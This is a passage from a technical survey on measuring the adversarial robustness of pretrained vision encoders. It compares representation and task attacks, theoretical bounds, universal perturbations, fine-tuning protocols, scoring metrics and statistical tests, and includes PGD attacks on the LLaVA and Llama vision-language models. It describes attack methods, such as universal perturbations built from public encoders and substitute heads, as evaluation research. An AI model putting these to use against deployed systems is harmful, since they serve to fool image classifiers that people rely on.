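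On CIFAR-10, DeACL seems to raise robust accuracy from 1% to 73% under the representation attack, but PGD on the task leaves only 2%. Both attacks use the same budget, so the system's true robust accuracy is at most 2%, and the representation attack overestimated it by at least 71 points. For the standard encoder, the overestimate was only 1 point. DeACL trains the encoder to resist attacks on its representation, so a representation attack is weakest on the model DeACL is meant to improve. The last row shows a smaller error of the same kind, with DINOv2 leading DINO by 20 points under the representation attack even though both score 0% under PGD.

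STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, is a partial exception, because DeACL keeps 23% there even under PGD. Kowalczuk and colleagues, who trained DeACL on ImageNet, point out that STL10 is a subset of ImageNet and suggest that DeACL protects best on images like those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They applied the same two-stage scheme to a SimCLR encoder, using CIFAR-10 for both training and testing, and measured 56.55% robust accuracy after fine-tuning. The architecture and adaptation also differ, so the choice of images alone doesn't explain the gap between 56.55% and 2%.

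Their results also suggest a less favourable explanation for STL10. Robust accuracy was 75.59% on the training images, 19 points higher than on the test images. If ImageNet contains some of STL10's test photographs, DeACL may have trained on them, and the 23% could be too high for new photographs of the same kind.

Two choices in the experiment may make DeACL look worse than it would in other experiments. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained it with a budget of 4/255 but attacked it with 8/255, so they didn't measure how well it resists perturbations of the size it was trained to resist. They also trained all the heads on clean images, and a different head on the same encoder might have done better.

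The segmentation attack was SegPGD, a version of PGD that first concentrates on pixels the system still labels correctly and later gives similar weight to the others. Scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 0 to 1. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the DeACL system scored 0.30 under the representation attack and 0.02 under SegPGD, while the standard system scored 0.06 and 0.00. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, DeACL scored higher than the standard system under the representation attack (0.31 against 0.06) but lower under SegPGD (0.03 against 0.06). It also scored lower without an attack, at 0.36 against 0.45.

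In depth estimation, DeACL reduced the error from 1.28 to 0.92 under the representation attack, but only reduced it from 1.79 to 1.71 under the task attack. The ranking of the two ordinary DINOv2 encoders also depended on the attack. The base model had a lower error than the small model under the representation attack (1.29 against 1.54), but a higher error under the task attack (2.74 against 2.60).

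Task attacks are not always stronger than representation attacks. On another segmentation dataset, ADE20k, the representation attack reduced the base DINOv2 system's score to 0.00, while SegPGD reduced it to 0.01. A researcher with access to the head should therefore run both and keep the more damaging result for each image. A private head is not a good reason to skip the task attack, because an attacker may still be able to train a substitute using the public encoder and labelled images, which are easy to find for common tasks.

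### How a small movement can cross a decision boundary

An encoder can become much more stable without making the system more robust. For example, suppose an encoder represents a typical cat as $(1, 0.3)$ and a typical dog as $(-1, -0.3)$, and the head outputs "cat" whenever the second coordinate is positive. The allowed perturbations can move a representation anywhere within an ellipse around it that extends 2 units along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.

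- A representation attack looks for the largest movement, so it moves the cat 2 units along the first axis, to $(3, 0.3)$ or $(-1, 0.3)$. The head still outputs "cat".
- A task attack moves the cat only 0.5 units, to $(1, -0.2)$. The head outputs "dog".

Robust training then shrinks the ellipse to 0.5 units along the first axis and 0.4 along the second. The largest possible movement falls by 75%, but a task attack can still reach $(1, -0.1)$ and change the prediction from cat to dog. DeACL's results could arise in the same way, although Kowalczuk and colleagues didn't measure the directions of movement.

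Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove when a small movement is guaranteed to be harmless. Let $z_j$ be the logit for class $j$, $w_j$ the head's weights for that class, and $y$ the class that the system predicts for the clean image. No allowed perturbation changes the prediction if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

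The right-hand side is the distance from the clean representation to the nearest decision boundary. In the example, this distance is 0.3 and the largest movement after robust training is 0.5, so the condition fails. But a head that uses the first coordinate has its boundary 1 unit from the cat's representation, and no allowed perturbation can move the representation that far. The same encoder can therefore be provably robust with one head and easy to fool with another.

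The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the direction of movement. Before robust training, a cat at $(1, 0.8)$ fails the condition with the original head, since its representation can move 2 units. The cat is still safe, because its representation can move only 0.5 units towards the boundary.

Nern and colleagues measured how many images meet the condition, using two encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained with labels, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder's accuracy under attack was 42.2%, but only 13.4% of images met the condition. On Intel Image, a set of scenery photographs, the ImageNet encoder's accuracy under attack was 85.3%, and 56.2% of images met the condition. The attack failed on every image that met the condition. These results are not certificates, because Nern and colleagues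 estimated the largest movement with an attack, which may not have found it.

Average movement can still help predict where an encoder's robustness will carry over. For the ImageNet encoder, it was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. These distances share a scale because they all come from one encoder. The accuracy of linear probes under attack fell as movement rose, from 85.3% on Intel Image to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. A developer who runs a representation attack should use images from the intended task, since stability on the pretraining images may not carry over.

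### A guarantee for every task at once

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, derive a limit on the loss under attack that applies to any task. Their encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution $p(z|x)$ instead of a single vector, and the head classifies samples $z$ from it. They measure how far an attack changes this distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The bound is

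$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

where $x'$ ranges over the allowed versions of $x$, and $M$ is the largest loss the head can incur. The expression under the root uses neither labels nor a head, so a developer can reduce it during pretraining. The proof has three main steps:

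1. An attack changes the distribution of $z$. The expected loss can rise by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn the clean distribution into the attacked one.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.
3. The KL divergence under a task attack is at most the largest KL divergence that any allowed perturbation can cause. Averaging over images and moving the average inside the root gives the bound.

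Unlike ordinary distances, the KL divergence does not depend on the scale of the coordinates. Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same factor, which leaves the divergence unchanged. If the clean and attacked distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$.

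The same formula shows that the bound is useless for ordinary encoders, such as standard SimCLR or DINO encoders, which output one fixed vector for each image. Nguyen and colleagues note that such an encoder is the limiting case in which $\sigma$ approaches zero. In that limit, any movement of the mean makes the divergence infinite.

The bound can be loose even for an encoder with random outputs. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so Nguyen and colleagues cap it by giving every class a probability of at least $e^{-M}$, which doesn't change the predicted class. With ten classes and $M=3$, probabilities range from about 0.05 to 0.55. The loss is then at least about 0.6 on every image, and at least 1.2 on any image the head misclassifies.

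Suppose the clean loss is 0.7, close to the minimum, and the worst perturbation moves the mean by $0.45\sigma$. The divergence is then about 0.1, and the bound on the loss under attack is about 1.37. Since this exceeds 1.2, the system could be wrong on every image without violating the bound. The bound guarantees correct answers on half the images only if the worst perturbation moves the mean by less than about $0.13\sigma$. More classes make the bound looser, because $M$ has to exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

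A loose bound can still lead to a good training objective. Nguyen and colleagues added the divergence to SimCLR's loss and compared the result with RoCL, using heads trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, their encoder kept 42.56% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and RoCL kept 40.27%. At 16/255, the figures were 14.29% and 9.55%. Their encoder has random outputs, so PGD should average its gradients over several samples, but they don't mention doing this. The lead at 8/255 is only about 2 points, small enough that a weaker attack on the random encoder could explain it.

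### One perturbation for many systems

DeACL's results show that a failed representation attack is poor evidence of a robust system. A successful one is much more informative.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, show that an attack designed against the encoder alone can fool many different systems built on it. Their attacker has the encoder and an unrelated set of images, but doesn't know the task, the head or the pretraining data. A generator network learns a single perturbation to add to every image. It is trained to move the attacked images' representations away from the clean ones and to alter fine texture, a change that Zhou and colleagues expect to affect many tasks. An attacker who can design a new perturbation for each image is at least as strong as this one.

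The tests covered fourteen kinds of encoder and four classification datasets, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255 and two sets of images for training the generator. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the average success rate ranged from 66.9% to 83.0%, depending on the pretraining method. A visible patch covering 3% of the image had an average success rate above 91% against each of these encoders. The attack also works without a trained head. On STL10 images, it reduced the mean average precision of a retrieval system built on SimCLR from 73.58% to 21.76%.

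The same experiments show how much the ranking of encoders can depend on the task. When the generator learned from CIFAR-10 images, a different ImageNet encoder resisted best on each dataset:

| Task | Encoder with the lowest attack success rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 70.1% |
| STL10 | DeepCluster v2 | 45.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | SimCLR | 64.3% |
| ImageNet | MoCo v3 | 65.5% |

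The attack doesn't use the downstream task, so these differences come from the heads and the images. Robustness also depends on the pretraining data. SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, had the lowest average attack success rate of the fourteen when pretrained on ImageNet, but the highest, 88.4%, when pretrained on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR are more robust than most of the others. This conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 encoders better than the ImageNet ones, among which SimCLR ranks seventh.

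### Four ways to adapt an encoder

Robustness also depends on how the developer trains the system. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $h_w$ a head with weights $w$, and $\ell$ the loss on the task. Researchers who evaluate robust pretraining mainly use three protocols:

- **Standard linear evaluation** trains a linear head on clean images and keeps the encoder fixed: $\min_w \mathbb{E}\,\ell(h_w(f_{\theta_0}(x)),y)$.
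- **Adversarial linear evaluation** also keeps the encoder fixed, but trains the head on attacked images: $\min_w \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h_w(f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)),y)$.
- **Adversarial full fine-tuning** trains the encoder and the head together on attacked images, starting from $\theta_0$: $\min_{\theta,w}\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h_w(f_\theta(x+\delta)),y)$.

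Many developers use a fourth protocol, standard full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on clean images.

The cat-and-dog example shows how the two linear protocols can give different results for the same encoder. Suppose a few unusual cats have a negative first coordinate. A head trained on clean images will then favour the second coordinate, which classifies all of them correctly. But an attack can easily push the second coordinate across the boundary, so a head trained on attacked images uses the first coordinate instead and gets the unusual cats wrong. The gap between RoCL's two CIFAR-10 scores, reported earlier, also comes only from how the head was trained.

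Even among heads trained on clean images, the training settings affect the result. When Nern and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the CIFAR-10 probe on their CIFAR-100 encoder, the increase in cross-entropy under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Smaller weights shrink the logits, which can reduce the change in loss without altering any prediction, so the drop doesn't prove that the probe classified more attacked images correctly. A comparison of heads should therefore measure accuracy as well as loss.

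Pretraining may contribute little to a good result after adversarial full fine-tuning, since adversarial training can produce robustness from random initial weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training from scratch with all the labels reached 44.50% accuracy under attack, slightly more than their pretrained encoder with a head trained on clean images. With only 1,000 labels, training from scratch reached 15.26%, while the pretrained encoder still reached 37.56%. To measure what pretraining adds, a researcher needs to compare the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch with the same recipe and number of labels.

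Standard full fine-tuning can destroy an encoder's robustness or improve it. Nern and colleagues adapted their two encoders to CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Training on clean CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 encoder: clean | CIFAR-100 encoder: under attack | ImageNet encoder: clean | ImageNet encoder: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 70.9% | 42.2% | 92.4% | 15.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94.2% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
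| Linear head, then full fine-tuning | 93.9% | 1.4% | 98.5% | 44.5% |

The CIFAR-100 encoder is 26 points ahead of the ImageNet encoder with a linear head but 34 points behind after full fine-tuning. These gaps are only a rough comparison because the ImageNet encoder received enlarged images, but full fine-tuning clearly changed the two encoders in opposite directions. It raised the average movement of the CIFAR-100 encoder's representation from 0.98 to 8.93. The ImageNet encoder was already very unstable on CIFAR-10, with an average movement of 15.7, and fine-tuning reduced it to 12.6. Attacking the representation before fine-tuning could not have measured either final system, and Nern and colleagues found no relationship between average movement before fine-tuning and robustness afterwards.

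### Which rankings survive fine-tuning?

Çağatan and colleagues found that their ImageNet ranking of eight encoders largely carried over to other datasets with linear probes (a correlation of 0.79) but hardly at all after fine-tuning (0.12). Those figures are for attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. For universal perturbations, the correlation was 0.83 with linear probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

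Eight models are too few to measure these correlations precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.79, and about −0.64 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.12. These ranges overlap a lot, so the apparent effect of fine-tuning on per-image attacks could be partly chance. But it agrees with Nern and colleagues' results, which makes it more credible.

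Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses that remain after fine-tuning. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues' universal attack still worked well after they fully fine-tuned a MoCo v2+ encoder. A company that fine-tunes a public encoder therefore shouldn't assume that this removes the encoder's weaknesses.

The largest change was the CIFAR-10 reversal under FGSM described earlier. Before fine-tuning, SwAV had the largest relative loss of accuracy among the eight models (79%) and the supervised encoder had the smallest (53%). After fine-tuning, SwAV had the smallest (17%) and the supervised encoder the largest (35%). The rankings before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of about −0.8, so fine-tuning almost reversed the order. On CIFAR-100, the correlation is only −0.3. SwAV moved from last place to fourth, and the supervised encoder from first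 to third.

A one-step attack can't show that fine-tuning made SwAV robust. If raising a pixel by 0.02 fools the classifier but raising it by 0.03 doesn't, an attack that makes a single jump of 0.03 misses the adversarial example. Fine-tuning may have curved the loss so that such misses are more common. SwAV's 19.4% robust accuracy with the linear probe is strong evidence of fragility, but its true robust accuracy after fine-tuning could be far below the measured 79.9%. Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoder kept only 3.9% robust accuracy after training on clean images, even though it had first been trained adversarially.

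A ranking by FGSM with linear probes therefore doesn't predict a ranking by FGSM after fine-tuning, at least on these two datasets. A researcher would have to attack each fine-tuned system with a stronger set of attacks to find out whether the order of their true robustness also changed. FGSM is still useful as a quick first test, because failing it is enough to show that a model is fragile.

Çağatan and colleagues also compared the encoder with the head by dividing the average change in the direction of the logits by the average change in the direction of the representation. With linear probes, this ratio explained between 56% and 85% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, it explained between 5% and 52%. This supports the idea that a linear head can turn similar changes in the representation into very different changes in the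 output. The measurements cover only eight models and use FGSM, so the relationship could differ under iterative attacks.

### Segmentation and detection

Rankings from classification are even less reliable for other tasks. Çağatan and colleagues attached a full segmentation network to each frozen encoder and found no strong correlation between the system's robustness and the encoder's robustness on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC, every system lost between 73% and 78% of its clean mIoU, so there was little difference to rank. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network. Kowalczuk and colleagues' results make this less certain, because their DINO and DINOv2 systems also collapsed under attack, even though each added only a linear layer to the encoder.

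Two encoders that were about equally robust on ImageNet differed more in object detection. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which both reduce redundancy between the coordinates of the representation, averaged 36.5% and 37.0% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. When Çağatan and colleagues used the same frozen encoders to detect people, mean average precision under attack was 21.9% for Barlow Twins and 14.0% for VICReg. Training the encoders along with the detector changed the order again, with SwAV losing the smallest share of its precision (72%) and the supervised encoder the largest (89%). The detection attack was designed to transfer between models, so a stronger attack on each detector might change the ranking.

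### Matching the test to the user

A developer who has already chosen a task and a training method should test the finished system, including any fine-tuning. Others have to choose a protocol that resembles the expected use.

| User | System to test | Attack to use |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher who doesn't know the future tasks | The encoder alone, and the encoder with linear heads for several different tasks | Representation attacks and task attacks |
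| A researcher comparing pretraining methods | Each encoder with a linear head trained on the same clean images | Task attacks, with representation attacks as an addition |
| A developer who will freeze the encoder but can train a robust head | Each encoder with a head trained on attacked images | Task attacks on the complete system |
| A developer who will fine-tune on clean images | Each complete system after the planned fine-tuning | Task attacks, and universal perturbations made from the public encoder |
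| A developer who will fine-tune on attacked images | Each complete system after adversarial fine-tuning, and one trained from scratch | Task attacks on all of them |
| A company with a public encoder and a private head | The company's complete system | Representation attacks, and task attacks through a substitute head |

The publisher has the hardest problem, because no set of tasks covers every future use. Robustness on several tasks is better evidence than robustness on one, but the publisher should name the tasks, heads and images its robustness claim covers. Kowalczuk and colleagues propose a more demanding solution, training the encoder against attacks on each intended task as well as on its representation.

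## Which score should be compared, and how large must the difference be?

After running the same attacks on two models, a researcher knows for each image whether each model was right before and after the attack. There are several ways to turn these records into a score, and the choice can change which model appears more robust. This is most likely when the models differ in clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack.

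### Four ways to score the same attack

Suppose we test two models on 100 images. An attack with a budget of 4/255 lowers model A's accuracy from 80% to 40% and model B's from 60% to 36%. A is 4 points more accurate under attack. The relative drop is $(C-U)/C$, where $C$ is clean accuracy and $U$ is accuracy under attack. B looks more robust on this score because its relative drop is 40%, compared with 50% for A.

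The attack success rate on correctly classified images usually equals the relative drop in accuracy. If model A gets 80 of 100 images right and the attack fools it on 40 of those, both are 50%. The two can differ if a study measures accuracy on all the altered images, because an attack may accidentally correct a mistake. If this happened on 2 of the 20 images that A gets wrong, A would score 42% on the altered images and its relative drop would be 47.5%, but the success rate would still be 50%. An image that the model gets wrong before the attack should count as a failure whatever the attack does, because the unaltered image is within every attack budget.

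A low relative drop can reflect a poor model. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image is right 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes, including cats. No attack can lower that accuracy, so its relative drop is zero.

Another option is to compare the models only on images that both classify correctly without an attack. Suppose B's 60 correct images are all among A's 80. Under attack, each model is still right on 36 of these 60 shared images, so they tie at 60%. A is also right on 4 of its other 20. Its larger relative drop comes entirely from those 20 images, which B misclassifies even without an attack. The tie can't be inferred from the averages alone, since with the same totals A's score on the shared images could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. However, the shared set changes with every pair of models, and in a comparison of many models it may shrink to a few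 easy images.

The last score measures how large a change the attack needs. For each image, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier $F$ has size

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : F(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

which is zero if the model is already wrong. In the two-pixel example, the dog has a score of $-0.08$, and shifting both pixels by 0.01 can raise the score by at most 0.05. Its smallest perturbation is therefore just over 0.016 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median of these sizes when an attack has no budget, because such an attack should always succeed eventually. An attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the sizes it finds are upper bounds on $r(x)$.

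| Score | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 40% | 36% | If someone attacks every input, how often is the system still right? |
| Relative drop, or attack success on correctly classified images | 50% | 40% | What share of the model's correct answers can the attack spoil? |
| Accuracy under attack on images both models classify correctly | 60% | 60% | Which model holds up better on images that both can handle? |
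| Median smallest perturbation | 3/255 | 1.7/255 | How large a change does it take to fool the model on a typical image? |

For a developer choosing a system, accuracy under attack is usually the best main score, reported alongside clean accuracy. A beats B on both, so the developer has no reason to prefer B despite its smaller relative drop. Relative drop is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how fragile a model's correct answers are.

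Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If attackers alter a share $\pi$ of the inputs, a model with clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy $U$ under attack has an overall accuracy of $(1-\pi)C + \pi U$. A third model with 70% clean accuracy and 45% under attack would have higher overall accuracy than A only if attackers altered more than two thirds of the inputs.

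### Why one budget is not enough

All of these scores except the median depend on the chosen budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes replacing scores at a single budget with a curve over all budgets. Such a curve can plot accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

A's curve starts at 80%, above B's 60%, but falls steeply, passing 50% at 3/255 and reaching 40% at 4/255. B's curve falls more gently, to 36% at 4/255. The curves cross just before 5/255, and B is ahead from there. At 8/255, A is at 10% and B is at 25%. A reaches zero at 10/255 and B at 16/255. A researcher who tests only at 4/255 would call A more robust, but testing only at 8/255 would reverse the ranking.

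The height of the true curve at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $r(x) > \varepsilon$. The median smallest perturbation is therefore the budget at which the curve passes 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve. If we connect the points above with straight lines, the mean is 3.5/255 for A and 4.1/255 for B. B has the higher mean despite its lower median because it remains accurate on some images at budgets where A fails on every image.

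Crossings also occur in real models. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the error of five small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD. The table shows their results converted to accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
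| Robust loss, from work on provable defences | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty on small margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Penalty on small margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. These accuracies are upper bounds, so the true curves may not cross, but the 19-point gap at 8/255 makes a crossing likely. Risse and colleagues also prove that curves can cross repeatedly. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second.

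Despite this, 12 of the 22 recent papers they surveyed gave results for only one budget. Testing only at the training budget is particularly risky. Risse and colleagues found that networks trained against a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had curves that bent at about 0.1. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, with training pushing the decision boundary only just beyond the tested distance.

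Changing the budget matters less when all the models were built to be robust. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard by their accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.3 and 0.7. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9485, which means that a typical model moved by one or two places. A single budget is therefore enough to tell the top of that list from the bottom, but not to order models with adjacent ranks.

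The same paper shows that accuracy at one budget and the mean smallest perturbation can rank models in opposite orders. On 500 generated images, a model labelled "Sehwag" kept 89.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, compared with 87.2% for one labelled "Rebuffi_extra", a difference of only 10 images. But the mean smallest perturbation that another attack found was about a third larger for "Rebuffi_extra" (1.86, compared with 1.39 for "Sehwag").

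The budgets tested should include those in the threat model and increase until accuracy reaches zero, as Carlini and colleagues advise. The largest meaningful budget depends on the images. In samples that Risse and colleagues examined, the closest two images from different classes were 0.27 apart in $\ell_\infty$ for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 apart for German traffic signs. The image halfway between those two traffic signs is within 0.035, or about 9/255, of both. No classifier can give that image both labels, so at this budget any classifier must fail on at least one of the two signs. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding budget is about 34/255.

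An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve in one run, without a full attack at each budget. With PGD, the researcher can use binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image. A perturbation that succeeds at one budget is also allowed at every larger budget, so the final curve should count the image as misclassified at all of them. This removes any rises in accuracy as the budget grows. Such rises would reveal a flawed attack, so the researcher should first look for them in the original results.

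### Scores near the floor

When an attack leaves almost no correct answers, the remaining differences between models are weak evidence of which is more robust. *Beyond Accuracy* shows this floor effect across 326 ImageNet classifiers, scoring each by its accuracy under attack divided by its clean accuracy. The switch to AutoAttack described earlier reordered the models and cut the average score from 0.20 to 0.04. It also reduced the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03.

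A large difference between models can disappear when an attack pushes all their scores close to zero. Under the paper's own protocol, 25 fine-tuned self-supervised models averaged 0.24 and their supervised counterparts 0.16. Under AutoAttack, both groups averaged 0.07. The groups could still differ at smaller budgets, so this result doesn't show that they are equally robust. The original lead isn't reliable either, because the paper's protocol takes the geometric mean of the scores under FGSM and ten-step PGD. A model that scores 0.40 under FGSM and 0.10 under PGD therefore gets 0.20, although its true robust accuracy is at most 0.10. Running AutoAttack at several smaller budgets would better test whether the lead is real.

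The AutoAttack runs probably also allowed smaller perturbations than the paper's protocol. Adversarially trained models averaged 0.52 under the paper's protocol and 0.68 under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget should not raise their scores. If the budget was smaller, the ordinary models fell almost to zero even with that smaller budget, and the floor effect would be even stronger at the original one.

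If the budget is too small, both models score close to their clean accuracy, and the comparison mostly reflects which one is the better classifier. Budgets are most informative when the attack fools each model on a substantial share of images, but not on almost all of them.

### LLaVA and Llama: a small drop from a low start

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared two language models that accept images. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and Llama 3.2 Vision uses a larger image encoder with a more complex connection to the language model. They attacked the models using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and tested them on 500 questions about photographs. Relative drops in the table are calculated from the reported accuracies.

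| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA relative drop | Llama relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 8% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 10% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 12% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 23% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 41% | 25% |

At the largest budget, 255/255, LLaVA lost 36.0 points, while Llama lost 10.2 from its clean accuracy of 41.6% in that run. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama could be considered more robust in this experiment, but note that LLaVA kept the higher accuracy throughout. LLaVA had the smaller relative drop at budgets up to 16/255, and Llama had the smaller one at the two largest budgets. At 255/255, LLaVA's accuracy was still 20 points higher than Llama's, which the drop alone does not show.

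Llama's clean accuracy is lower than the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports on the full dataset, which is a reason for caution. Fox and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to details of their setup, such as the prompt format. They argue that this matters little because they compare changes in accuracy. But an attack can't spoil an answer that is already wrong, so a faulty setup can make the drop in accuracy smaller. A fairer comparison would first fix the setup and then use only questions that both models answer correctly without an attack.

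The accuracy curve also suggests that the attack was weak. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, although a larger budget should never raise accuracy. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, including one with a different correct answer, so LLaVA's 51.4% accuracy at that budget is hard to explain as robustness. The experiment shows that small perturbations reduce both models' accuracy, but it does not establish which model is more robust.

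### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with a suitable score and budget, a small gap may be due to the choice of test images. Suppose A scores 45% and B scores 42% on 1,000 images. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{1000}+\frac{0.42\times0.58}{1000}}$$

or 3 points plus or minus about 4.3. The interval includes zero, so the gap could easily be chance.

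But the scores are not independent, because both models were tested on the same images. Images that both models get right or both get wrong do not help to separate them, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the images on which they differ. If only A is right under attack on $b$ images and only B on $c$ images, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. The table shows two ways to get the same scores of 45% and 42%.

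| Result under attack | Models fail on similar images | Models fail on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 370 | 165 |
| Only A right | 80 | 285 |
| Only B right | 50 | 255 |
| Both wrong | 500 | 295 |
| McNemar's statistic | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| $p$-value | about 0.009 | about 0.2 |
| Paired 95% interval for A's lead | 0.8 to 5.2 points | −1.6 to 7.6 points |

The $p$-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model. The evidence for A's lead is fairly strong in the first case and weak in the second. If a paper reports only the two averages, readers cannot tell these cases apart, so the results for each image should be public.

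The number of images needed depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on a share $q$ of $n$ images, the paired interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{q/n}$ on either side of the gap between their scores. The gap has to be larger than this for the interval to exclude zero.

| Test images | Models disagree on 13% | Models disagree on 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |
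| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

A true gap of exactly this size would reach significance in only about half of experiments. The gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach significance in 80% of them.

When both scores are near zero, a large ratio between them may rest on very few images. If model A scores 1% and model B scores 0.3% on 1,000 images, A is right on 10 images and B on 3. If these are 13 different images, an exact McNemar's test gives a $p$-value of about 0.09.

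Sampling can also change the order in a ranking of many models, even with 10,000 images. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 ImageNet images at random 100 times and ranked models by their accuracy under AutoAttack on each sample. The correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images averaged 0.907.

McNemar's test applies only to right-or-wrong results. For the median smallest perturbation, the researcher can use the bootstrap instead:

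1. Draw 1,000 images from the 1,000 test images with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the median for each model on this sample, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The same method works for distances between representations, provided the researcher resamples images rather than pairs of images. Measures such as overlap risk compare pairs, and 1,000 images form almost 500,000 of them. These pairs are not independent, because each image appears in 999 of them, so resampling pairs would make the interval far too narrow.

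### Differences between training runs

The intervals so far apply to two fixed sets of weights, which is enough for a developer choosing between two finished systems. They don't cover the broader claim that one pretraining method produces more robust encoders than another, because rerunning a method with a different random seed would produce a different encoder.

Suppose we pretrain three encoders with each method. Accuracy under attack is 47%, 44% and 41% with method A, and 43%, 41% and 39% with method B. The averages differ by 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 6 points on either side (using Welch's $t$-interval, which allows for the small number of runs), so the experiment doesn't show that method A is better. Testing each encoder on more images would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having so few runs.

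Pretraining takes a lot of compute, and for many public encoders only one set of weights exists. In that case, any conclusion about robustness should be limited to those weights and not extended to the pretraining method. Heads take much less compute to train, so a researcher can train several on each encoder with different seeds and report the average and the spread. But five heads on one encoder are not five independent tests of the pretraining method, because they all share any peculiarity of that encoder.

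For random starts in the attack, the researcher should use the per-example worst case instead of averaging accuracy, with the same number of starts for both models. Repeating the whole set of starts with new seeds also helps. If the combined score changes by a point from one set to the next, the attack has not converged well enough to support a one-point gap between the models.

### Comparing many models

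The usual p-value threshold of 0.05 is too lenient when a study makes many comparisons. Eight encoders form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally robust, we would still expect 1.4 of the 28 p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance.

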